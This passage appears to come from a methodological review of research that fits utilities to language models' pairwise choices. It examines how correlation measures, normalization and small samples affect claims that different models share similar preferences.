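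The comparison uses Spearman's correlation, so neither the zero nor the unit of each model's utilities matters. The median correlation between two models is about 0.79 for question categories, and the correlations for industry sectors are mostly around 0.5 to 0.6. Both lists are very short, though, so these estimates are imprecise. If we treat the ten categories as a sample of possible categories, a correlation of 0.79 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.3 to 0.95. For nine sectors, a correlation of 0.55 has an interval from about −0.2 to 0.9.

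One category also contributes a lot to the agreement on questions. Wang and colleagues let models write whatever they liked, then constructed questions that would elicit similar text. Nearly every model prefers these "leisure" questions to all others. If two models both ranked this category first but had nothing else in common, we would still expect a correlation of 0.27 over the ten categories. If they both rank it first and their correlation over all ten is 0.79, their correlation over the other nine is 0.71.

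Wang and colleagues conclude that all 20 models share similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. That is too strong for the occupational tasks, where several pairs of models have correlations near or slightly below zero. They also found that models tend to agree more with others of similar strength. Independent noise can't explain this, because if weak models were just noisy versions of strong ones, a weak model would agree more with a strong model, whose vector isn't noisy, than with another weak one. So weak and strong models seem to prefer different tasks, unless the weak ones share the same errors. The matrix of Mazeika and colleagues could be used for the same test, by checking whether each weak model's utilities are closer to those of GPT-4o or to those of other weak models.

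The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* covers newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. It ranks people, companies and countries by each model's choices in thousands of pairs. The Center reports "clear differences in who AIs favor", while *The One-Word Census* (2026), a study of how often models give the same short answers, cites the dashboard as showing that models "rank the world nearly identically". The two statements may be compatible. The first could mean that the models favor some people over others, even if they all favor the same people. If it instead refers to differences between models, two long rankings can have a correlation of 0.95 and still place a few well-known names very differently. A published correlation matrix and a list of the entities on which the models differ most would make the claims easier to assess.

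Other recent studies fit utilities without focusing on similarity between models. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) studied only GPT-5.1 and planned to compare it with other models later. A panel of 23 experts rated 48 principles of good teaching, and Autenrieth wrote three scenarios for each principle: one that follows it, one that is neutral and one that violates it. GPT-5.1 chose between the two scenarios in each of the 10,296 possible pairs ten times, and the fitted utilities matched 92.79 percent of its preferences.

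A comparison of models on these 144 scenarios would probably find high agreement whatever the models think about education. Suppose every model places each principle's good scenario one unit above the neutral one and the bad scenario one unit below. Suppose also that models differ in how much they like the subject of each principle, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The utilities of two models with unrelated likings would still have a correlation of 0.73. To compare their views on teaching, it would be better to compute the utility gap between the good and bad scenarios for each principle, then correlate the 48 gaps.

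*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares the same model's preferences across five deployment contexts. In each context, the model chose 20 times between every pair of 50 outcomes, for a total of 122,500 choices per model across the five contexts. An earlier experiment in the same study found that a change of context can alter how a model ranks countries. If two models differ no more than one model does between two contexts, it would be misleading to say they have different values.

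Zhou and Ackerman's data would suit a new test of convergence. Their seven models are all recent, and the fitted utilities predict held-out choices almost equally well for each. Accuracy averages 93.6 percent for Qwen3.5 9B and 95.6 percent for the larger Qwen3.6 Plus. Differences in noise would therefore matter much less than they did among models from 2023 and 2024.

These studies handle normalization as follows:

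| Study | Choice model | Zero | Unit | Similarity measure | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Thurstonian, free σ | not stated, probably the mean | not stated, probably the standard deviation | cosine; average spread among five models | none for the convergence result |
| Wang and colleagues | Bradley-Terry with penalty and position term | mean, through the penalty | choice noise, in Elo points | Spearman between models | errors carried through to sector scores |
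| *LLMs Contain Multitudes* | Thurstonian, fitted separately for each context | irrelevant for ranks | irrelevant for ranks | Spearman and average change in rank between contexts | significance tests corrected for multiple comparisons |
| Autenrieth | Thurstonian, free σ | not stated | not stated | none, since there is one model | spread of the experts' ratings |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Thurstonian, fitted separately for each domain | mean of each domain | separate for each domain | utilities used within each model | bootstrap intervals for the writing tests |
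| Nutter and colleagues | Thurstonian, σ fixed at 1 | irrelevant for decisiveness | choice noise | decisiveness before and after training | standard deviation over four implanted behaviors |

The post *brief explorations in llm value rankings* uses Bradley-Terry scores only to rank each model's values, so it also doesn't need to set a zero and a unit.

### When two measures agree

Few studies report both a Pearson and a rank correlation for the same data. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports both for the scores that seven language models gave to the same texts. The average Spearman correlation between models was 0.52 over all the qualities scored, but 0.85 for sentiment and 0.32 for integrity. The Pearson correlations were broadly similar, so outliers do not explain why agreement varied so much between qualities.

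Wang and colleagues fitted Elo scores to estimate how features of a question, such as obscenity or a distressed tone, affect a model's willingness to answer it. They fitted the scores twice, once with each model's own labels for the questions and once with labels based on a vote among all the models. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.64 (Pearson) or 0.62 (Spearman). Changing the labels therefore affected the results far more than changing the correlation coefficient would.

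Neither data set includes an outcome like an asteroid devastating the Earth, so neither shows whether shared catastrophes make the two coefficients differ on the 500 outcomes of Mazeika and colleagues. But if the utilities are z-scored and lie between about −3 and 3, five disasters at the bottom of the scale account for only 9 percent of a vector's variance, so the convergence trend would probably look much the same with Spearman's correlation.
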